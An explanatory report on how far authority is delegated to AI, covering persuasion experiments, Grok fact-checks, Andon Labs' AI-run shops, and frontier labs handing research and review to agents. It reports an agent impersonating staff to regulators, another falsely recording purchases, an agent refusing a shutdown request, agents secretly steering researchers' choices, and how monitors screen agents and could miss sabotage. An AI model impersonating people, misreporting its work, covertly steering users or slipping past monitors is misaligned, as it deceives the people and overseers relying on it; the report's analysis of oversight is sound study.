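A chatbot can also change minds by arguing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, comparing AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive, even though the experts could choose their issues, do research in advance, practise for hours and win £1,000 bonuses.

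In the last experiment, which measured behaviour, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

AI's advantage came mostly from producing more information, faster, than any person could type. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Experts may also do better face to face than when they have to type.

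The experiments show what AI can do when somebody tells it to persuade. They don't show that chatbots push users towards particular views in ordinary use, and users can end a conversation at any time. But the results make an operator's choice of instructions more important. If an operator told a popular chatbot to promote a cause, its users would face more claims in a few minutes than they could reasonably check.

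### Governments as authors of the rules

Governments also want to set these instructions. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A Chinese chatbot that refuses to discuss a banned subject is applying a limit that the company built in because the state required it.

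The United States has taken a narrower route. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Its main example of an ideology to keep out is diversity, equity and inclusion. Suppliers can meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as their system prompts.

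The American order covers only what the government buys, so a company can sell a different model to everyone else. But maintaining two versions costs money, and some suppliers might instead adjust their existing model for everyone. Under the order, the government, as the customer, also judges whether an answer is neutral, and many of the questions will be about the government itself.

Both governments treat what a model says as something that people can specify and a company must deliver, so neither is acting as if control has already passed to the model.

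### The model, the company and the user

There is some evidence that Grok's verdicts are independent of its owner's wishes. Renault and colleagues found that both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Musk, who had backed Trump's campaign, presumably would not have chosen that pattern. No person makes the individual judgments, and xAI can't predict each one. But the company decides what Grok should aim for and can rewrite its instructions if it dislikes the results, so this independence lasts only as long as xAI allows it.

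Users could limit the company's power by checking the answers, but few seem to read the sources. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 44% of those who get news from chatbots trust it, but only 4% regularly click through to the original. On X, even careful users often get no source to check. Only 30% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren examined named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 10% offered no evidence.

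Users do judge the chatbot, though. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs roughly as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew the verdict came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines, which didn't happen with Perplexity. On X itself, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. People are choosing which chatbot to believe, and this limits any one company's influence but doesn't establish whether a claim is true.

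The company therefore arguably has the most control over what Grok tells people, though its control is crude and only some of them believe what Grok says. A user who knows nothing about the city's libraries and accepts Grok's verdict is still formally free to decide what to believe, but much of the real authority has passed to the chatbot and, through its training and instructions, to xAI.

An individual can easily take this authority back by asking another chatbot or reading a newspaper. Taking it back could become harder for X's users as a group. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who estimated how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok arrived, Community Notes had fewer contributors, notes, ratings and requests than expected from the earlier trend. Other changes at X could explain part of the drop. But Grok often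 answers hours before a note appears, so volunteers may see less point in writing one. If enough of them leave, too few people will remain to rate the notes that AI now writes.

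## Companies: Project Vend and what firms let AI agents decide

Each system described so far makes one kind of decision, such as setting a rent or judging a post. Running a company requires many kinds, including choosing products, suppliers, prices and staff, and noticing when money is running out. Since 2025 a few experimenters have handed nearly all of these decisions to AI agents in real shops and published accounts of what the agents managed and where they needed human help.

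### A shop in an office fridge

In early 2025 the AI developer Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, which later reported that another Claude model proposed common prices in a simulated market. The shop, as described in *Project Vend*, consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The experimenters nicknamed the agent Claudius, told it to make a profit by stocking popular products, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

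Claudius chose the products, searched the web for suppliers, set the prices, decided when to reorder or drop an item, and answered customers' requests on the office messaging system. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work, restocking the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Its email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment, so a foolish order would reach a real supplier only if a person passed it on.

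The shop lost money. The steepest drop began with an employee who jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, after which others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking costs, bought a lot of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It made other mistakes that most human shopkeepers would have avoided:

- A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.
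- It charged $3 for a Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out.
- For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up.
- It offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

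Claudius's strangest failure began on 31 March 2025, when it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what caused this.

Anthropic blamed the commercial mistakes on poor tools and on the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too willing to grant requests. Customers could lower their own prices by asking, so they ended up with some of the authority that Anthropic had delegated to Claudius.

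### Better tools and less freedom

Anthropic then switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and the shop did much better. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on this second phase, says that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on. The shop also expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic published the results of both phases as charts, without a total profit or loss. For some sense of scale, a message between two of its agents listed revenue of $2,649.20 for the quarter so far, against a target of $15,000. It also listed the remaining gap as $12,287.25, about $64 less than the correct figure.

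Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also required it to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Prices rose and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. The shop improved partly because people had taken some discretion away from the agent.

People also kept control of spending. Anthropic gave Claudius no means of paying, so that it would always check with a person before buying anything. Claudius chose what to buy, but its purchases still count as approval on the scale of delegation used earlier for the tax office.

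#### An agent supervising an agent

Anthropic also had a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, supervise Claudius as its chief executive, setting sales targets and deciding on financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop more than a discount would have.

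Cash refused one request in nine, but it was a weak supervisor because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash, its chief executive.

#### When people had to step in

Both agents were ready to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to employ anyone. In a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee convinced Claudius without evidence that his whole department had backed a certain name. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive, and the experimenters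 had to reinstate Cash.

Anthropic's employees were playing a game with the agent, and ordinary customers would probably try less hard to trick it. The Wall Street Journal's reporters tried very hard to trick a similar machine in their newsroom. They talked it into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### A store in San Francisco

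In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a proper shop. It gave Luna, an agent built on Claude models, $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a store in San Francisco and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna designed the brand, commissioned a mural and picked the stock, which includes candles, games and Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence. Luna had narrower powers than a chief executive, although Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes it as effectively being one.

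| Matter | What Luna does | What Andon Labs does |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and budget | Works within them | Sets both |
| Premises | Arranges the decoration and security system | Signed the three-year lease |
| Stock, prices and opening hours | Decides | Watches for broken rules and can intervene |
| Hiring | Advertises, interviews and selects | Legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay |
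| Dismissal | Recommends | Reviews the recommendation and carries it out |

A second program continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff if Luna breaks them, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). For most daily decisions, this review happens after Luna has acted.

The shop, Andon Market, published a blog post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, in reply to sceptics. One of them had asked for logs that separated Luna's decisions from people's. The post says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. It gives a few examples, but examples chosen by the agent can't replace the logs. The Next Web concludes that every important decision so far has followed a human prompt. Both accounts could be right if Luna makes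 the small decisions alone and people prompt the important ones.

#### What the store lost

After five months, the balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026). etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts the store's income at about $20,000 and the cost of using the AI model at about the same.

The budget can't have covered all the store's costs. If the income went back into the balance, the store spent about $59,000. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month plus the AI bill would come to $57,500, leaving about $1,500 for all the stock and wages. Andon Labs presumably paid some costs separately, in which case the real loss was well above $39,000.

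Some of Luna's decisions were bad. It priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, although it normally sells for $25. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront.

Two visitors from a Boston hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, ran into a different problem in June. Customers order by talking to Luna on a telephone, but Luna was offline. An employee in the shop could have taken their money, but Andon Labs had not authorised the staff to accept payment. The visitors then spent about two weeks trying to buy two mugs by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

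### A café in Stockholm

According to Futurism, Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the café's funds had fallen from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) to 18,486 kronor in under three months. New cafés often lose money at first, so the loss alone doesn't prove that Mona managed badly.

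Mona's orders are better evidence. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

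The problem with the eggs cost little, and the staff could see it. More seriously, and out of the staff's sight, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson is nevertheless optimistic about what agents can do. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said that the café had passed a Swedish labour inspection and that he no longer thinks people could run the office vending business much better. He also guessed that companies like Walmart might be two years away from complete replacement. Andon Labs' business depends on interest in such agents, and its store and café had not made a profit.

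The company also let about 25 Fortune journalists test an agent by having it buy supplies for a conference. The agent refused requests for firearms and recognized a letter on hotel paper as a forgery. But it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods barely arrived in time.

One journalist told the agent to shut itself down and hand control to a person, and it refused. The journalist was in the position of a customer telling a cashier to resign, and an agent that obeyed such a request from anyone would be useless. The refusal would show a loss of human control only if Andon Labs couldn't switch the agent off either, and nothing in the account suggests that.

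### Who fired the late employee?

*Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, August 2026) reported that Luna had dismissed a shop worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs believes this was the first time an AI manager had fired anyone.

The logs make it doubtful that Luna decided this. It had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so the lateness continued. An Andon Labs staff member told Luna to look up its own rules, and it then recommended a formal warning, according to The Indian Express. The staff member replied that people had already talked to the employee several times, listed other problems and asked Luna to consider whether this was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after this reply, and Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

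Petersson admitted that this was "a leading question". Andon Labs had the formal authority throughout, and its staff member seems to have had most of the real authority too. The software approved what a person had proposed, whereas the usual worry is that a person will approve whatever the software proposes. An outsider who saw only the recommendation and the sign-off would have thought that the idea came from the software.

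Andon Labs later reran the scenario with seven top models and said that most would have made the same decision. If the reruns included the leading question, they mainly tested whether the models would follow the question's suggestion.

Luna is a lenient manager when left alone. It gave no warning for 27 late arrivals, and in July it recorded "no issue" when an employee opened the store 91 minutes late. But according to etailment, Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna didn't follow labour law unless the workers paid attention to it. Petersson also says that more ruthless models made more profit in tests and that developers are increasingly training models that way, so the next AI manager may be less lenient.

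### What the law allows

Under current American and European law, an AI system is not a legal person, so it can't own property or be a party to a contract. Delaware, where many large American firms are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a human being. British companies need at least one human director.

These rules let software do a lot, because a company is a legal person and can let a program act for it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can make a contract that binds whoever uses them, even if no person has looked at the terms. If Luna orders 1,000 toilet seat covers, the company behind the store has to pay for them.

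An American appeals court used similar reasoning in a dispute about shopping agents. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity, whose browser can search Amazon's store and buy items for its user, and a judge had blocked the browser from doing so. The Ninth Circuit lifted the block on 4 August 2026. Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, quotes the court's conclusion that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", since the agent acts only on the user's instructions. The ruling concerns access to computers, not contracts, and the case continues.

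Legally, then, the shopper has acted. But an agent that searches the store gives her only a short list, and she never sees the products it left out or learns why. She has the formal authority to buy any coffee machine on Amazon, but the agent and the company that designed it have the real authority over which ones she considers.

Responsibility can be harder to assign inside a firm. Manchon and his co-authors describe a "functional innocence" in which everyone along a chain makes a defensible choice and can honestly say they decided nothing. They want firms to name a person who answers for what each system does.

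### Jerry Davis and the company with no employees

Jerry Davis, who teaches management and sociology at the University of Michigan, thinks companies could soon do without people almost entirely. In *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (2026), he calls such a firm an "algorithmic corporation". It would rent what it needs, using software to coordinate workers hired through an app, contract manufacturers and a delivery service.

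Parts of this already exist. The delivery company DoorDash has about 23,700 employees and 8 million couriers who are not employees, or roughly 340 for each employee. On some American nursing apps, nurses compete for a hospital shift by naming the lowest hourly rate they would accept. Davis expects AI agents to extend these methods by using people's data to work out the least each worker would accept and the most each customer would pay.

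People own and profit from DoorDash and the nursing apps, so most of what Davis fears is a shift of power from workers and customers to owners, as in the Uber case. That shift could happen at companies that still have staff, and even a company without staff could have a human owner who can sell it or close it.

He also quotes the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who argues that if an algorithm controls a company, the company's rights to own property, make contracts and spend money on political campaigns become "effectively rights of the algorithm". American states compete to attract company registrations and make it easy to create a firm whose owners are anonymous. LoPucki concludes that governments would find it virtually impossible to regulate who or what controls such firms.

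Another legal scholar, Shawn Bayern, has described how a company might lose its last human member. A founder sets up a limited liability company, a flexible form of American business, whose governing agreement requires it to do whatever a certain program decides. She then gives up her membership. Courts may well refuse to accept this, and many states dissolve such a company once it has had no members for a set period.

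If it worked, nobody would have the right to change the program's goal or switch it off. In every case so far, somebody has had that right. Even then, a court could order the company dissolved or freeze its bank account, if it could find them. The company would also have to earn enough to pay for its own computing, and Luna's store took in only about as much as its AI model cost to use.

Davis thinks governments can prevent the worst of this with fairly ordinary laws. They could give everyone who meets certain minimum standards the rights of an employee, limit personalised pricing, and require companies to disclose their owners and directors so that only humans can hold those positions. The last measure would address LoPucki's problem most directly, but only if the states that profit from registering anonymous companies adopted it or the federal government overruled them.

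### What ordinary firms have delegated

Andon Labs runs its shops to find out how agents fail, which few businesses can afford to do. Evidence of what ordinary firms delegate to agents comes mostly from surveys, which measure several things that are easy to confuse.

An insurer whose marketing staff write leaflets with a chatbot is using AI. If it is also introducing agents that summarise claims in more and more of its offices, it is scaling agents. If the agents pay claims below $200 before anyone has looked at them, it is letting agents decide, at least on small claims. An insurer could use AI and scale agents for years without letting them decide.

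The US Census Bureau has regularly asked American firms since 2023 whether they use AI, and the share that say they do has risen. This figure does not reflect how much each firm uses AI, so a florist who asks a chatbot to write a job advert counts as much as a bank with hundreds of models.

In *The state of AI in 2025*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling agents somewhere in the business. A firm can be scaling agents even if a person approves everything they propose, so this figure does not show how many firms let agents make decisions. The OECD's survey of managers had a similar problem.

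The British survey of financial firms described earlier came closer to measuring who decides, and it found that hardly any firms had given their agents broad autonomy. Finance is heavily regulated, so other industries may have gone further.

#### Counting actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured delegation by examining actions that agents took through the service the company sells to software developers. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of these actions, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

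These figures measure delegation more directly than a survey does, but they have limits. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic often can't see what happens at the customer's end. A person who is "involved in some way" may only have given the first instruction. At 0.8%, 8,000 of every million actions would still be irreversible, and the figure doesn't distinguish a thank-you note from a cancelled order. Nearly half of the activity was software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo, so the share of irreversible actions could be higher in other work.

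The same study found that people supervise an agent differently as they get used to it. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong, which may be more effective if they really are watching.

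Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi doubt that people can keep this up. In an August 2026 position paper, summarised in EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), they argue that users who are constantly asked for approval will pay less attention to each request, and that long reliance on automation can erode the skills needed to supervise it. Losing those skills would make delegated authority harder to take back, even if the company still had the legal right to do so.

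There is some evidence that jobs are changing in a way that would make this matter. EconoTimes also reports on an April 2026 study of more than 20 companies in four groups of industries, by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the AI applications they examined, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time running processes by hand. The researchers found no consistent change in the skills these jobs required, so the study doesn't settle whether the supervisors are losing the ability to do the work themselves.

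## AI laboratories: how much of their own research they have handed over

The companies that build AI agents also use them to build the next ones. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An agent that spoils the training of a new model could do wider harm than one that orders too many candles for a shop, because it could affect everyone who uses the model, including the researchers who rely on it to build its successor.

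The most detailed account of this delegation is *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, from Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour. In it, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) call the delegation of AI research and development to AI agents "handoff". In their view, handoff will be complete when agents develop their own successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of the work. They divide handoff into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it.

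Most of the figures come from the AI companies, which choose what to publish. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that a new team would develop products for monitoring AI agents, so it also has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Doing the work

By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. At OpenAI, agents did 5.7 workdays of work for every workday of a human researcher. Agents also generate and filter the text that new models learn from, and they help supply the reward signal, the score that determines which answers a model learns to prefer. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the companies are close to fully handing over the work itself.

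The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, suggest that this is an overstatement. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents could complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely with the kind of work, and agents completed 79% of tasks in monitoring a training run but only 25% of those in writing the code that runs finished models.

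If an agent fails at two out of three full-day tasks, somebody still has to notice and fix the failures. The failed attempts presumably count towards the 5.7 workdays too.

The share of code that agents write is also a poor measure of who does the research. Suppose a researcher spends a morning working out why a model keeps making a mistake, then asks an agent for a 500-line program to test her explanation. The agent has written all the code, but she did the hard part, which was coming up with the explanation. Pistillo and colleagues themselves warn that such measures reward quantity and will soon be too close to their maximum to be useful.

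### What it means that Claude "leads" 26% of the work

Anthropic has published a figure that comes closer to measuring authority. It uses a 0-to-5 scale of automation that the research organisation Epoch AI proposed in Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. The table applies the scale to a researcher who wants to know whether training a model on more mathematics would improve its reasoning.

| Level | How people and AI divide the work | The mathematics example |
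|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI takes no part | The researcher does everything |
| 3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts under close direction, and people make the choices | She specifies each experiment, and an agent writes the code and runs it |
| 4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a general request, and people supervise, correct and approve | She asks the question, an agent designs and runs the experiments, and she checks the answer |
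| 5 | AI works without any human involvement | An agent notices that the model is weak at mathematics, finds a remedy, tests it and deploys it |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was at level 3, where people direct the agents closely. Levels 1 and 2 cover lighter use of AI. None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

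Level 4 is approval on the scale of delegation used earlier for the tax office, because a person has to accept the result. The index can't show whether that person studied it carefully or accepted it with little scrutiny.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using internal records such as Slack messages. The company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The ratings could easily be too high, because an agent leaves a long written record of its work, and a researcher can solve a problem on a walk without writing anything down. Anthropic could check this by having its researchers rate a random sample of the same tasks.

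An average also may not show where agents are in charge. Suppose a company has ten projects with ten tasks each, and agents lead 26 of the 100 tasks. If those tasks are spread evenly, people still direct most of every project. But agents could lead every task in two projects, in which case few people at the company might know those two in detail. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report any line of research in which agents lead every task.

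### Reviewing the work

Nobody could check everything that 30,000 agents do, so Anthropic uses other AI systems to monitor them. One monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. Mint reports that this monitor analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Afterwards, a second monitor reviews the transcripts, which record what the agents did. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and people read about 50 of the most serious.

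Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues work it out from the share that the second monitor flags, which is one to two in every thousand:

100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million, and 100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million.

Fifty out of 50 million is 0.0001%, and 50 out of 100 million is half that. OpenAI's figures from March 2026 imply that its monitors passed between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' transcripts to people.

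The estimate of a millionth covers only dedicated safety reviews on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. People at the company see more of what its agents do than that, because researchers read their own agents' results and engineers check the agents' code. This ordinary supervision takes so long that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic has also reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond.

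Reading a few more transcripts at random would be unlikely to uncover sabotage. If 100 of the week's 50 million transcripts contained it, someone who read 50 at random would have about a one in 10,000 chance of finding any. The monitors make the search feasible, much as Medicare's models do for its 500 fraud investigators, but people then depend on the monitors to recognise the problem. A monitor and an agent built on similar models may also miss the same problems, as Claudius and its AI chief executive did.

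It is unclear how well the human reviewers at the end of this chain spot problems. Anthropic said it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Apollo has tested some of both companies' automated monitors by inserting known failures into transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing human reviewers the same way, which would be equivalent to planting wrong recommendations among the lender's files. American airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice.

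They also want companies to publish how long they take to act on a warning. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

Pistillo and colleagues also warn that if people can review only 50 transcripts a week, a surge of 5,000 flags would take years to clear. This is less convincing, because Anthropic's reviewers already pick about 50 out of 100,000 flags, so 50 may be the number they choose to read rather than the most they could read. Pistillo and colleagues concede that reviewers could probably speed up in an emergency, but doubt this would be enough.

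### Making the decisions

In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% figure to mean that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI agents. This is inconsistent with the body of the paper, where they describe decision-making as the least advanced of the three parts, with people still setting the overall direction of research and making the "consequential go/no-go decisions", such as whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. These decisions remain with chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and other senior staff.

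The evidence supports the second account. At level 4 a person approves the result, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, so a rising share of AI-led work can't show that agents decide on safety or release. They give no example of a company that has let an agent approve a release, and write elsewhere that companies "may soon begin" to delegate such decisions.

Part of the confusion may come from the word "handoff". Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) used it to mean people handing over significant decision-making power to AI systems. The November definition also includes writing and checking code. The handoff is well advanced by the November definition but has barely begun by the May one.

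Some smaller decisions are moving to agents, though. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction. This is a substantial transfer, because whoever chooses the experiments also determines what evidence the person in charge will see. If she asks whether a new training method is safe, and an agent runs ten tests that all miss its main flaw, she will still make the final decision, but on evidence that doesn't show the flaw.

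People may also follow an agent's advice too readily. In a trial published by Anthropic, AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option in a research decision, and the people they were helping chose that option 86% of the time. This is less worrying if those people would often have chosen it anyway, for example because it was plainly the best option.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest two ways to find out whether executives are really making the decisions. Companies could slip flawed agent proposals in among the real ones and record how many of the flawed ones executives reject. They could also publish a list of decisions that only people may make. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which ones.

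Another useful figure would be how much computing power agents can use without human approval. An agent that may choose any experiment but can run only small ones has limited influence on a company's research. Anthropic has reported that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, but this doesn't show how much of that total agents could use without approval.

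These figures all concern authority that companies delegated. Several incidents in 2026 were instead failures of control, in which agents did things nobody had permitted.

### Why companies might hand over the rest

Speed gives companies a reason to delegate the remaining decisions too. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows how strong that reason can become. If agents take over a share *p* of the work and do it *s* times as fast as people, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

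1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

Suppose a project takes people 100 hours and agents work ten times as fast. Handing over the first 10 hours cuts the total to 91, so the project goes only 1.1 times as fast. Once agents do everything except the last 10 hours of review and decisions, the project takes 19 hours. Handing over those 10 hours also saves nine hours, but it nearly doubles the speed because it cuts the total from 19 hours to 10.

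A company whose rivals have taken this last step would face a lot of pressure to follow. But the calculation holds only if agents review and decide as well as people do. If they don't, the company may release a faulty model sooner.

### How much AI has sped up research

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

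METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain this.

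METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. On a simple reading, AI's own contribution would then be

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

That is still less than a doubling, so METR's central estimate is closer to Anthropic's August statement than the headlines suggest. But the uncertainty is large, and the same calculation gives about 2.4 at the upper end of METR's interval.

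METR thought Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a separate review of that report (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had announced it might soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI.

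The estimate has obvious weaknesses. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be unlike most research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

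Anthropic may have handed little authority to AI, even if its progress has doubled. METR learned that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions matter less so far. McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

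Anthropic's staff see a much bigger effect on their own work. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that users of the company's best internal model told METR they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may be overestimating, but Amdahl's formula could also explain the difference. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes only about twice as fast.

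### Plans for 2027 and 2028

Pistillo and colleagues write that the companies expect to complete the handoff between 2027 and 2028. They cite two sources, neither of which commits a company to removing people from the process. One is a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which shows what Clark expects. The other is a September 2026 post by OpenAI about its progress in automating research.

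OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can make further progress on deep learning and alignment. OpenAI could meet that goal without handing over all of its research if people still chose the AI's research questions and approved its results. In November, OpenAI added that its reporting "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor).

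Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. In *When AI builds itself*, the company writes that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived and isn't inevitable, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The document doesn't set a date for removing people from AI development.

Some observers instead use the automation index to estimate dates. Benjamin Todd, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that this research might be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

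The first of these forecasts requires only that the growth Anthropic has reported continue. The second also depends on a choice by the company. Agents can move from level 3 to level 4 by getting better at research, but they reach level 5 only if Anthropic stops requiring people to approve their results. It could keep that requirement even if its agents rarely made mistakes, although Amdahl's law suggests that doing so would slow its research more and more.

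The companies could also take work back from their agents. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Losing the agents would therefore seriously set back a typical team's research but not end it.

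## Whether delegation adds up to a lasting loss of control

A company that hands one decision to software can usually take it back. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis holds that many such steps could still add up to a loss of control that nobody can undo, even if nobody ever seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, developed the idea, and most of the later debate responds to them. Their argument has five premises:

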